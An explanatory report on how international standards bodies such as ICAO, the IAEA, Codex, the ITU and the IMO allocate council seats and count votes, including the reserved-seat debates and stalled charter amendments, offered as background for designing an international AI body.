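# How International Technical Standards Bodies Allocate Seats and Votes, and What This Implies for an AI Body

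## What these bodies do and what a seat or a vote decides

International technical standards bodies are organizations in which countries, and sometimes firms, agree on common rules for things that cross borders, such as aircraft, ships, food, radio signals, and radioactive sources. Among the best known are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes food standards, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In all of them, experts draft a text, governments comment on it, and some group of members adopts it. The bodies differ greatly in who belongs to that group and how it counts votes. These differences have drawn new interest because people who want an international body for artificial intelligence (AI) tend to model it on one of these organizations, often the IAEA.

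In this report, a technical rule is any standard, recommended practice, limit or guideline that one of these bodies adopts, binding or not. The definition is broad so that the bodies can be compared.

### Four technical rules

The two-digit number painted near the start of a runway in Lima or Oslo gives the runway's magnetic heading in tens of degrees, so a runway pointing due east is numbered 09. The convention comes from an ICAO standard. American airports drop the leading zero, and the United States has notified ICAO of the difference.

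The IAEA's limit on radiation doses came from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a group of scientists who do not represent governments. The ICRP recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 in any single year. For the public, ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives a limit of 1 millisievert a year, on top of a natural background of roughly 2.4. The IAEA's *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2014), which seven other international organizations co-sponsored, uses the ICRP's limit for workers. Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, and its state and territory counterparts then based a national code on the IAEA text. The United States instead limits workers to 50 millisieverts a year with no averaging, according to *International Framework Comparison*, a table from ORSIF, a group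 concerned with the safety of hospital staff who work around X-rays.

Codex sets limits on veterinary drug residues in meat, such as 200 micrograms per kilogram for the antibiotic oxytetracycline in beef muscle. An exporter can test against that limit before shipping, and an importing government that rejects meat below it will be expected to explain why. The Commission regularly adopts new limits of this kind, most recently at its 49th session (Tomorrow's Food and Feed, *Codex Alimentarius*).

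Most readers will have used the ITU's Recommendation H.264 today. The standard, which the ITU wrote jointly with two other standards organizations, specifies the format of a compressed video stream and how a device turns that stream back into pictures. It leaves the method of compression open, so manufacturers can compete on compression while a phone from one company can still play video from another company's camera.

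### The bodies themselves

ICAO grew out of the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention) and took its permanent form on 4 April 1947. Its 193 member states meet every three years in an Assembly and elect a Council to run the organization in between. An amendment enlarged the Council from 36 members to 40 on 12 June 2026, and on 20 November the Assembly elected Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye to the new seats (Thome, 2026). ICAO maintains over 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the Convention. Each state carries them out through its own law, and a state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, which is known as filing a difference.

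The IAEA was established on 29 July 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force. The Statute gives it the task of writing safety standards, which is separate from its better-known work of inspecting states to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA had 180 members in November 2024, according to its *List of Member States*. In September 2026 its General Conference approved Timor-Leste, which will become the 182nd member once it deposits its papers, according to 华声在线's *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026), a Chinese news report. The safety standards have three tiers: short statements of principle, requirements, and detailed guides. They bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the IAEA assists. Otherwise, states adopt them at their own discretion, according to the preface to the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006).

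Codex belongs to two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). It first met in 1963 and has grown from 30 members to 189, according to ISAAA's *Six Decades of Ensuring Food Safety with Codex Alimentarius* (2023). The members are 188 countries and the European Union. More than 240 other organizations may attend as observers, which can speak and submit papers but not vote. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Who we are* lists 171 of them as non-governmental. The Commission produces food standards, guidelines and codes of practice, including thousands of numerical limits. All are voluntary, though world trade law gives countries a strong reason to follow them.

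Governments founded the ITU, the oldest of the four bodies, in 1865 to manage the first international telegraph networks, and it joined the United Nations family in 1949. It has 194 member states and, unusually, over 1,000 Sector Members, which are firms and other organizations that join one of its branches, according to the ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*. Its standards branch has more than 6,000 Recommendations in force. They become mandatory only when a country writes them into national law. The ITU, which is not a neutral judge, says compliance is high because leading companies help to write them. It also maintains the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds its members.

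Two other bodies have arrangements that these four lack. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers general industry, and its members are national bodies rather than governments. Each country has one, and it is often private. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) covers shipping and can bring binding changes into force without waiting for each state to ratify them.

| Body | Began | Full members | What it adopts | Whether its rules bind |
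|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 1947 | 193 states | Over 12,000 standards and recommended practices for aviation | States follow a standard or notify ICAO that they differ; recommended practices are advisory |
| IAEA | 1957 | 182 states, counting Timor-Leste | Nuclear and radiation safety principles, requirements and guides | Only in the IAEA's own operations and those it assists |
| Codex | 1963 | 188 countries and the European Union | Food standards, guidelines and codes of practice | No |
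| ITU | 1865 | 194 states | Over 6,000 telecommunication Recommendations; the Radio Regulations | Recommendations no, Radio Regulations yes |
| ISO | 1947 | More than 170 national bodies | Industrial and management standards | No |
| IMO | 1958 | More than 170 states | Amendments to shipping conventions, codes and guidelines | Amendments to conventions yes, guidelines no |

### What a voting design has to settle

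Someone who designs such a body has to decide who may join, who sits on the governing council, how to count votes, what firms and experts may do, and how an adopted rule takes effect.

Entry can be nearly automatic. According to FAO, any member of FAO or WHO can join Codex by notifying the head of either agency that it wishes to. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board of Governors must recommend a new applicant and the General Conference must then approve it, and both must be satisfied that the state is able and willing to meet its obligations.

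A governing council is a smaller group of members that makes decisions between full assemblies. The ICAO Council and the IAEA's 35-member Board each seat roughly one member in five. In ICAO, a panel of experts sends its proposal to the Air Navigation Commission, a technical body under the Council. The Commission seeks comments from states and industry, revises the proposal, and sends a final version to the Council, which decides. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes the full process. The IAEA's Board approves the publication of safety standards. A state without a seat can comment on a draft but can't vote on it, which is why states campaign hard for seats. Both bodies keep some seats for members with large aviation or nuclear sectors. Codex has no equivalent stage because the full Codex Commission adopts its standards.

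Firms can join the ITU as members, or as Associates, who pay less and take part in a single study group. In Codex, industry associations attend as observers. Experts may attend as government delegates or, like the scientists of the ICRP, sit in their own right. An adopted rule may take effect through national law, or on a set date unless members object. It may also have no effect in a country that declares it will not follow it.

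### How votes are counted

Consensus means that a body adopts a text without a vote because no member presses a formal objection. It is weaker than unanimity because a delegate who dislikes a draft can let it through by staying quiet. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, and a qualified majority is any higher threshold, most often two-thirds. Bodies that use these thresholds normally give each member one vote. Under weighted voting, a member's vote counts for more or less according to a measure such as population, economic turnover or the tonnage of its merchant fleet.

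Suppose a five-member body is considering a draft limit on a chemical. Three countries of 10 million people each are in favour, and two, of 30 and 40 million, are against.

- By simple majority the draft passes, three votes to two.
- With a two-thirds threshold it fails, since three of five is 60 per cent and four votes are necessary.
- With votes weighted by population it fails badly, 30 to 70.
- By consensus it fails as soon as either large country objects.

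Now suppose the two large countries want a limit and the three small ones do not. The draft loses three to two under a simple majority and wins 70 to 30 under the weighted count. Any counting rule therefore favours somebody, and delegations know this when they negotiate one.

The effect of a voting threshold depends as much on which members are counted as on the percentage required. In September 2023 the IAEA's General Conference adopted a resolution from Kazakhstan on the equal standing of members by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions (The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States*, 2023). Under the Statute the Conference counts members "present and voting", which leaves out abstentions, so the resolution had 98 per cent support. But the agency had about 178 members at the time, so only 56 per cent of all members voted in favour. If the Statute had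 required two-thirds of all members, the resolution would have failed despite almost no opposition, because some sixty states were absent or did not take part.

Formal voting thresholds also affect bargaining over decisions that never come to a vote. The Chicago Convention requires two-thirds of ICAO's Council, now 27 of 40 votes, to adopt a standard into an annex. In practice the Council seeks the agreement of all its members, but a small minority that refuses to settle knows the others could outvote it. Under a unanimity rule, the same minority could block the standard until its demands were met.

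### Legitimacy

None of these bodies has a police force to enforce its rules. States decide whether to turn the rules into enforceable law, so the rules' effect depends heavily on whether states accept the body's authority. Legitimacy is the belief of those affected that a body has the right to make its rules.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing mainly about the European Union, distinguished two grounds for that belief. Input legitimacy comes from fair procedure, in which the people bound by a decision had a proper part in making it. Output legitimacy comes from good results, when decisions solve the problem people wanted solved. A passenger who has never heard of ICAO may trust its standards because aircraft rarely crash, which is output legitimacy. A small state that had its objections heard, lost, and still applies the standard is an example of input legitimacy.

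Councils somewhat weaken input legitimacy because a small share of an organization's members can adopt a standard. Adopting an ICAO standard takes 27 votes, equal to 14 per cent of the organization's 193 members. The IAEA's Board needs two-thirds of its members, or 24, for a quorum and decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. With a bare quorum and no abstentions, 13 governors could approve a safety standard for an agency of 182 states, and abstentions would lower that number further. The rules permit such narrow decisions, though neither body usually makes them. That possibility explains why ICAO consults every state before adoption and lets any state file a difference afterwards, and why the IAEA leaves most application to national discretion. These safeguards give states without a seat some of the say they would have had with one.

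### Speed, and why it can pull the other way

A rule goes through three periods. Drafting time runs from the proposal to a final draft, approval time from the final draft to adoption, and time to effect from adoption to the date on which the rule applies. Headline figures often combine these periods. ICAO's estimate of about two years for a typical standard covers drafting and approval but not time to effect, although many states struggle to meet the dates from which certain standards apply. A working paper for the ICAO Assembly proposed that the Council look into the root causes of this difficulty.

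The IAEA's ten fundamental safety principles took longer. The Board asked for a unified text in 1995, drafting meetings began in 2000, and the Board approved the result in September 2006. The document was short, and states remained free to ignore it in their own activities. The drafters had sought a broad international consensus because they wanted principles that all members held. That aim plausibly accounts for some of the six years between the first drafting meetings and approval, though merging three older texts from separate fields would have taken time anyway.

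The basic conflict is between fairness and speed. Each additional comment round or right to object gives more members a fair part in the decision but lengthens drafting or approval. A body can save time by letting fewer members decide or by outvoting the reluctant ones, but it then depends on those reluctant members to put the rule into law. Saving months before adoption can easily lead to years of delay afterwards.

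Delay also weakens a body's output legitimacy, because a late rule solves less of the problem. Codex's 2024 survey of how members apply its texts received responses from 134 of them, about 71 per cent of the membership. *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (Food Safety News, 2025) reports that they largely supported the standards but again raised concerns about timeliness. The respondents are probably the more engaged members, and their opinions about delay do not identify its cause.

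A country may never adopt a voluntary rule. In 2011 the ICRP cut its recommended limit for radiation to the lens of the eye to an average of 20 millisieverts a year, and the IAEA's standard uses the same figure. The American limit is still 150 millisieverts, according to ORSIF's comparison.

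## Reserved and elected seats on governing councils

The ICAO Council and the IAEA Board both reserve seats for members with large aviation or nuclear industries. At ICAO, all members elect states to these seats, while at the IAEA the outgoing Board awards them. Defenders of reserved seats argue that major powers would ignore rules adopted by a council that excluded them. Critics answer that the seats divide members into two classes.

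### ICAO's three ballots

Article 50(b) of the Chicago Convention requires the ICAO Assembly, when electing the Council, to give adequate representation to three groups: states of chief importance in air transport, other states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, and further states needed to represent every major region. The Assembly holds a separate election for each group under its rules of procedure, which ICAO publishes on its election page.

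States that want a seat in Part One (air transport) or Part Two (navigation facilities) give notice within 48 hours of the Assembly's opening. The Assembly sets a maximum number of seats for each part. It votes on Part One within its first four days and on Part Two immediately afterward. A state that loses in Part One goes onto the Part Two ballot automatically unless it has asked not to. After a pause of about 48 hours for new candidates to come forward, members vote on Part Three, the regional part, which is open to any state without a seat.

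Each state casts one secret ballot in each part and may mark as many names as there are places. A candidate needs marks from a majority of the states that submit a ballot. States cannot vote against a candidate, but leaving a name unmarked has the same effect because the ballot still counts towards the total. If more candidates reach a majority than there are places, those with the most votes win. A tie for the last place leads to another ballot, and if that is also a tie, the President of the Assembly draws lots.

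The rules contain no measure of "chief importance". A state stands in Part One if it thinks it belongs there, and the other members decide whether to elect it, so the results depend on custom as much as on air traffic. In 2025 India, which has one of the world's largest domestic air markets, won its seat in Part Two, and the United Arab Emirates, which has one of the largest international airlines, won its seat in the regional part.

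ICAO's *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2026) show that 191 of the 193 members had sent proper credentials by the first day of voting in 2025. Six of these had lost their votes because they owed dues, and one of the other 185 did not vote.

| Part | Places | Candidates | Ballots cast | Votes needed | Winners' votes | Russia's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: air transport | 11 | 11 | 184 | 93 | 154 to 167 | 87 |
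| Two: navigation facilities | 12 | 13 | 184 | 93 | 150 to 176 | 62 |
| Three: regions | 14, raised from 13 | 15 | 183 | 92 | 139 to 170 | 63 |

The ten winners in Part One were the seven rich democracies of the G7, together with Australia, Brazil and China. Size did not bring a state extra votes. The United States received 156, the same as Australia and five fewer than Cuba received in Part Three. The highest totals went to Singapore and Saudi Arabia in Part Two. Over the three parts, 37 states stood for 36 seats, and only Russia failed to get one. Most of the competition evidently takes place before the Assembly meets, when states decide whether to stand. *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the four states that took the new seats on the enlarged Council in November 2026 won with between 110 and 133 votes.

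### How Russia lost

Eleven candidates stood for the eleven places in Part One, so Russia needed only to reach 93 votes. It received 87. The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025) linked the result to the invasion of Ukraine and noted that the Council had also condemned Russia for disturbing satellite navigation signals, which Moscow denies. Oleksii Kuleba, a Ukrainian minister quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia loses bid to secure seat on UN aviation authority council* (2025), argued that a country that breaks the Chicago Convention and flies uncertified aircraft cannot help to govern aviation. On his view, a reserved seat is conditional on good conduct. Article 50(b) mentions only a state's importance, but members vote by secret ballot and can apply any test they like.

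Russia immediately asked for a second ballot. Rule 60 provides that if too few candidates reach a majority, "there shall be another ballot" among the unsuccessful ones. ICAO's legal director advised that the rule did not apply because it refers to unsuccessful states in the plural, and only one had failed. The Assembly had also set eleven as a maximum, so it had no duty to fill every place. The argument from the plural looks weak, and on a plain reading Russia had a fair case. But the rule sets no limit on repeat ballots when only one candidate remains, so the Assembly could in principle have kept voting on Russia until enough members relented. The President ruled against Russia, which appealed and lost on a show of hands. Russia then asked the Assembly to decide, before Part Two began, whether to move the empty place to that part, and lost that vote too. Eritrea's delegate complained that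 the procedure marginalized states that were active in aviation.

Russia's support then dropped from 87 votes to 62, probably in part because of how many candidates each state could vote for. In Part One a state could vote for all eleven candidates, so a vote for Russia took nothing away from the others. In Part Two a state could vote for only twelve of the thirteen candidates, so voting for Russia meant leaving out another, perhaps a neighbour to whom it had promised its vote. Some members may also have thought that Russia should be elected in Part One or not at all.

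After Part Two the Assembly moved the empty place to Part Three, where Russia lost again. Belize had the fewest votes of the fourteen winners, 139, and on those figures would have lost if there had been only thirteen places. Neither Belize nor Mali, another Part Three winner, had sat on the Council before.

The 2022 Assembly had gone much the same way. Russia received 80 of the 86 votes it needed in Part One, again six short, and FlightGlobal reported that the Assembly's President called the situation unprecedented. The Assembly also moved the empty place to Part Three. It had meant its decision as a one-off, but in 2025 the President relied on it as a precedent for both the second ballot and the empty place.

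### The IAEA Board

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates some members of the next 35-member Board at least sixty days before the annual General Conference. It first designates the ten IAEA members that it judges "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Producing uranium and thorium, which the Statute calls source materials, counts as part of that technology. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and for each area that has none of the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member there. In practice the Board has designated thirteen members, because the top ten leave three areas uncovered. That number could change if the ten were spread differently.

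In the second step, the General Conference elects 22 members by area. They serve for two years, so about half of these seats are up for election each September, and a state can't run for consecutive terms. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again without limit.

| Area | Elected seats |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |
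| Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Far East | 1 |
| North America | 0 |
| Floating seat: Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or Far East | 1 |
| Floating seat: Africa, Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| **Total elected** | **22** |
| Designated by the outgoing Board | 13 |
| **Total** | **35** |

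North America has no elected seat because it consists of the United States and Canada, which have held designated seats since the first Board.

Each governor has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget and the appointment of the Director General need two-thirds. If all 35 governors vote, a simple majority is 18 and two-thirds is 24. The thirteen designated members therefore need five elected members to vote with them to pass an ordinary decision, but twelve designated members could block a budget by voting against it.

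In most years the General Conference's election is a formality, because the states in each area agree among themselves whose turn it is. This leaves out any state that no area group has accepted. The IAEA's secretariat does not assign states to groups, and groups need not accept anyone. Kazakhstan spent three decades trying to join one. In 2025 it announced that it would stand against the Philippines for the Far East seat, and the Far East group admitted it after hurried bargaining on the conference floor. Twelve members still belong to no group, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of the Board based on the agency's archives. At ICAO, such a state could stand in Part Three of the Council election without joining a group.

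### How the IAEA formula came about

After President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, the United States and seven other countries drafted the first version of the agency's statute. In August 1955 the United States sent the draft to 84 states, and 40 commented. The draft proposed a Board of 16 members. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, and five to other principal producers and contributors. The General Conference would elect the other six members. Israel commented that no major international organization used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body.

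Twelve countries met in Washington from February 1956 to revise the text: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most accepted that the leading contributors should have designated seats, but the countries disagreed about seats for producers of source material. Belgium, whose uranium came largely from its colony in the Congo, said that without the producers there would be no agency, and that they should sit on the Board "as a right accruing to them as producers". This claim was based on leverage and was fairly strong while uranium was scarce.

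Several governments objected. Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark, a rich country, warned of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". India objected most sharply. Its delegate said that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" the world had known. Egypt thought that states claiming superiority in atomic energy ought to prove it, a practical objection that nobody has fully met. In the 1990s an expert group largely agreed on criteria for designation but could not agree on how to weigh them.

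India also proposed dividing the world into eight regions as a solution, and the group adopted the scheme almost unchanged. The final text used the regions to spread the elected seats and to give a designated seat to the most advanced member of each region that the top five did not cover. The producers got much less than Belgium had asked for. Two seats would rotate among Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, none of which could hold one for two years running. One more seat went to a supplier of technical assistance.

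The conference that approved the Statute met in New York in September and October 1956, with 86 states present. The drafters united to defend what they called a "delicate balance". The Philippines wanted to turn the three seats for producers and the supplier into elected seats but did not press for a vote. Liberia's proposal to make Africa and the Middle East separate areas failed, as did a proposal from Egypt and three other states to guarantee the combined area two elected seats.

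The first Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, in 1957, had 23 members. Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States held designated seats as the five members most advanced in atomic energy technology. Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan held them as the most advanced in their regions, and Czechoslovakia, Portugal and Sweden held the three seats for producers of source materials and suppliers of technical assistance. The General Conference elected the remaining ten members. The thirteen designated members could therefore carry any ordinary vote without the support of any elected member. Designated seats have since fallen from 57 to 37 per cent of the Board, because later enlargements added mostly elected seats and an amendment that took effect in 1973 abolished the category for producers and suppliers.

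India had been the fiercest critic of designation, but the regional clause gave it a designated seat on the first Board, and it still had one in 1963 and 1973. By 1969 its delegate was welcoming the view that the Board had to combine geography with the need for the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously". Most of the states that might have led a campaign against designation in Asia and Latin America had seats under it.

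### The ITU and the IMO

The ITU reserves no seats for states with large telecommunications industries. Its Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years, elected a Council of 48 members in 2022. There were 13 seats each for Africa and for Asia and Australasia, nine for the Americas, eight for Western Europe, and five for Eastern Europe and Northern Asia. A state stands for one of its own region's seats, but members from every region vote.

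The IMO's Council resembles ICAO's, but its categories are based on shipping. Under Article 17 of the IMO Convention, as it applied in the 2023 election, ten seats go to the states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services and ten to other states with the largest interest in seaborne trade. Twenty more go to states that have special interests in shipping or navigation and whose election ensures that the Council represents every major region. The Assembly elects all forty members. A state can have an interest in providing shipping because it owns ships or because it registers them. Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries but few shipowners of its own, won a seat in the first category in 2023.

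Russia lost council elections at ICAO and the ITU in 2022 and at the IMO in 2023, although the three bodies allocate seats by quite different formulas. In the ITU election, the United States, China, Japan, India, Germany, France and the United Kingdom all won seats, though none were reserved for them. Big states usually win open elections because they have many embassies and favours to trade. A reserved category that still goes to a vote may therefore add less protection than its wording suggests, and mainly spare the major powers from competing with their neighbours.

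### Do reserved seats keep important states inside?

Russia's experience at ICAO comes closest to a test of how a Council seat affects a state's conduct. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 while it sat on the Council, and it stayed in ICAO after losing the seat later that year. The Russian aviation regulator called the vote "political and temporary" and said that Russia remained a full member and would keep working with ICAO. In the 2025 election, Russia voted and stood as a candidate in all three parts. A country whose airlines fly abroad needs other countries to recognize its certificates and licences, which is reason enough to remain a member. It is harder to say whether losing the seat has made Russia follow ICAO's rules less closely, because the conduct Ukraine complains of is tied to the war, which began before Russia lost the seat.

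South Africa held the designated seat for its area on the IAEA's Board of Governors from the first Board. In June 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt because of apartheid, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry. South Africa stayed in the agency and continued the secret nuclear weapons programme it had begun while it still held the seat.

The Soviet Union kept its designated seat throughout but often lost votes. In 1961 it complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority" on the Board, and called for a Board split equally between socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. The proposal failed, but the Soviet Union stayed. The guaranteed seat may have made defeat tolerable, but it is equally plausible that the Soviet Union stayed because it wanted an agency that checked other countries' nuclear material.

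The case for reserved seats looks stronger when a state is deciding whether to join. Hardly anyone in Washington in 1956 thought that the main nuclear powers would supply an agency that did not guarantee them a seat. When China joined in 1984, the Board agreed without discussion to recommend an amendment creating an extra designated seat, although members had by then disputed the elected seats for seven years without result. The amendment did not take effect until 1990, but China has been on the Board since 1984. It isn't possible to show that China would have stayed away without the seat, but the other members plainly did not want to take that risk.

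Another argument for reserved seats is experience. Designated members build up knowledge of the issues because they stay on the Board, while elected members must step down after two years. Designated members also run most of the reactors that the safety standards cover. This is a good argument for having experienced states on the Board, but the ban on immediate re-election causes part of the gap in experience. Developing countries complained in the 1970s that no other international organization had such a ban.

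The loss of equality is easier to measure. Of the 182 members, counting Timor-Leste, 169 have no designated seat and share 22 elected ones, about eleven of which come up for election each year. If these states took strict turns, each would sit for two years in every fifteen or so. In practice turns are unequal because the areas differ in size, and states without an area group never get one. The United States itself remarked in 1969 that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members". Iran has complained since 2015 of a "self-perpetuating" membership, which is accurate because the designated states vote on who will hold the designated seats the following year.

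ICAO's elections answer that complaint. A state of chief importance has to ask small states for their votes every three years, and Tuvalu's ballot counts as much as China's. If the members refuse, as they did with Russia, the refusal comes from the whole organization, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of a club. But the Council can then lose a state whose cooperation matters a great deal to air safety. Russia controls more airspace than any other country, and it can still comment on draft standards but cannot vote when the Council adopts them.

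The IAEA's full membership never voted on Russia's seat. The Board designated Russia again after the invasion, even though Russian troops had occupied Ukraine's largest nuclear power station. Having Russia on the Board was useful because the agency needed access to that station, though some members must have found the decision hard to accept. Whether designation or election is better depends on the council's purpose. Designation is better for a council that mainly deals with the states that hold dangerous material, because those states are the most likely to lose an election. If the council mainly writes rules that nearly 200 governments will apply, it has more to gain from letting all of them elect its members.

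Neither kind of seat carries a veto. The ten states elected in Part One in 2025 cannot block a standard on their own, because that takes fourteen votes in the present 40-member ICAO Council. Designated members of the IAEA Board vote on the same terms as elected members. In March 2022 the Board voted 26 to 2, with 5 abstentions, to call on Russia to stop its actions against Ukraine's nuclear sites, over the opposition of Russia and China, both designated members.

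## Why seat formulas are hard to change

Each organization's founding treaty fixes the size of its council and the main categories of seat, and amending the treaty takes two stages. First the assembly must approve the amendment, usually by two-thirds of the states present and voting. Then a set share of the members, again usually two-thirds, must ratify it through their own legal procedures and deposit proof that they have done so. States that abstain or are absent are not counted in the first stage, but in the second, a government that has no objection and never finds parliamentary time for the amendment holds it up as much as one that opposes it. A formula can therefore stay in force for decades after the conditions it was designed for have changed.

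| Body | Change in council size | Assembly approved | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 23 to 25 | 1961 | 1963 |
| IAEA | 25 to 34 | 1970 | 1973 |
| IAEA | 34 to 35 | 1984 | 1989 or 1990 |
| IMO | 32 to 40 | 1993 | 2002 |
| IAEA | 35 to 43 | 1999 | Not in force |
| ICAO | 36 to 40 | 2016 | 2026 |
| IMO | 40 to 52 | 2021 | Not in force |

Changing a seat formula takes longer than it used to, partly because more states have to be persuaded. Two-thirds of the IAEA's members was 50 states in 1963 and is 121 now.

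### ICAO and the IMO

Adding four seats to the ICAO Council took almost ten years, although no sitting member lost its place. The protocol to add them dates from 6 October 2016, as does a second one that adds two members to the 19 on the Air Navigation Commission. Each needed 128 ratifications. Ecuador supplied the last one for both on 12 June 2026, and they took effect at once, according to ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026).

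ICAO had set the target as a fixed number of ratifications, so it did not rise when more states joined. Two-thirds of today's 193 members would be 129, only one more than the fixed number. The difference would be much larger in a body that is still growing.

The ICAO Council then had to call an extraordinary session of the Assembly to fill the seats. On 20 November 2026 Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110. Türkiye's transport minister said 158 votes were cast, according to Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye, Uluslararası Sivil Havacılık Örgütü Konsey üyeliğine seçildi* (2026), so all four exceeded the majority of 80 by at least 30 votes. Ethiopia was Africa's sole candidate (ATC News' *Ethiopia Emerges as Africa’s sole candidate for ICAO Council seat*, 2026), which suggests that African states had agreed on a candidate beforehand. The four winners, from Africa,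 Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, will serve only until the next regular election in 2028.

The IMO's Council grew from 16 members in 1958 to 40 in 2002 through four enlargements, which are listed in Cyprus Shipping News' *IMO Council set to expand under approved amendments* (2021). In December 2021 the Assembly approved a fifth enlargement, to 52 members, because the IMO's own membership had grown. The Assembly hoped the change would take effect by 2025. That required acceptance by 117 of the IMO's 175 members, according to the IMO, and now requires acceptance by 118 of 176.

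By December 2025 only 35 states had accepted the amendments, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. Seven did so in 2022, sixteen in 2023, eight in 2024 and four in 2025, so acceptances were slowing with less than a third of the target reached. The Assembly again elected a 40-member Council in November 2025. The IMO can change the rules for ships' equipment without waiting for each state to ratify, but it has no such procedure for changing its Council.

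### The IAEA amendments that took effect

The original IAEA Statute left three of the ten elected seats "floating", meaning that more than one area could compete for them. South Africa later said the drafters had informally promised one of them to Africa and the Middle East. Morocco, that area's candidate for the seat, lost at the first election, in 1957.

In 1961 the General Conference approved by acclamation an amendment that added two elected seats and guaranteed three to Africa and the Middle East. At the same session it failed to elect the African candidate to the existing Board, which India called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some governors called second-class membership. The amendment took effect in February 1963, only sixteen months after the Conference approved it.

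The next enlargement was more contentious. A committee of the whole Board spent a year on it and produced eight competing proposals. The Board sent five texts to the 1970 General Conference without recommending any, and the Conference adopted one by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. By 1973 the agency had 103 members, so about 69 had to accept the amendment, some fifteen more than had voted for it. Enough members did so in under three years.

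Mayhew writes that the 1984 amendment for China's designated seat took effect in 1990, but a leaflet from the IAEA's legal office gives 1989.

### The 1999 amendment

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected Board seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23 per cent, but 15 per cent of the Board's seats. The sponsors cut their request to two seats in 1978 and still could not get agreement. For most of the next two decades the Board kept consulting at the Conference's request, but the allocation did not change.

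Japan tabled the text that broke the deadlock in 1998, and a year later the argument had narrowed to fractions of a seat. When three areas share a floating seat, each is said to have a third of it because it fills the seat one turn in three. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1999) includes the Board's records for 24 September 1999, when six areas disputed a single floating seat. South Africa's governor said it would be a pity to get bogged down over one-sixth of a seat. Australia's governor replied that no area was offering to give up its sixth. Argentina remarked that the areas themselves reflected a world that no longer existed.

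A week later the General Conference approved a Board of 43, with 18 designated members instead of 13 and 25 elected members instead of 22. Before the amendment takes effect, two-thirds of the members must accept it, and the Board must adopt and the Conference confirm a list that puts every member state into one of the eight areas. Both votes on the list require 90 per cent of those present and voting. After that, the list can change only if every area affected agrees by consensus.

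The second condition exists mainly because of Israel, which belonged to no area. In 1997 the Board's Chairman argued that barring such states from the Board contradicted the sovereign equality of members, on which the Statute bases the agency. He proposed a list drawn up by geographical proximity, which put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia (IAEA, *Article VI of the Statute*, 1997). The Arab states would not accept this placement before a comprehensive peace in the region, and the 90 per cent rule gave them the protection they wanted. If all 35 governors vote, four can block the list. In the Conference, eleven states could block it if as many voted as did on Kazakhstan's resolution in 2023.

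No list has followed. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft existed, some replied that even its existence would be too sensitive, and others that there were several drafts. Geography alone does not settle which area a state belongs to. The 1997 list put Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia, a more recent proposal by a group of sympathetic states put it in Eastern Europe, and the 2025 deal put it in the Far East group. That deal also covered Kyrgyzstan, and depended on no member objecting before the Board met in November. The sympathetic states had also suggested that an area which left an application unanswered should give up one nomination to the applicant, but this was not adopted.

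The 2025 Conference otherwise repeated its usual appeal to members to accept the amendment. The Director General reports on progress every second year, so no report was due in 2026. That year's Conference failed to agree on any of the five resolutions it traditionally adopts to guide the secretariat's work on subjects such as safety and safeguards, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, quoted by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. The Board election went ahead under the seat numbers set in 1973, and Kazakhstan was not among the eleven winners named in Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026).

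### Who has accepted it

The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) listed 68 acceptances in June 2025, when 120 were needed. Niger and Senegal have since accepted it too, bringing the total to 70, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. Forty-one of the 70 acceptances came in about the first five years.

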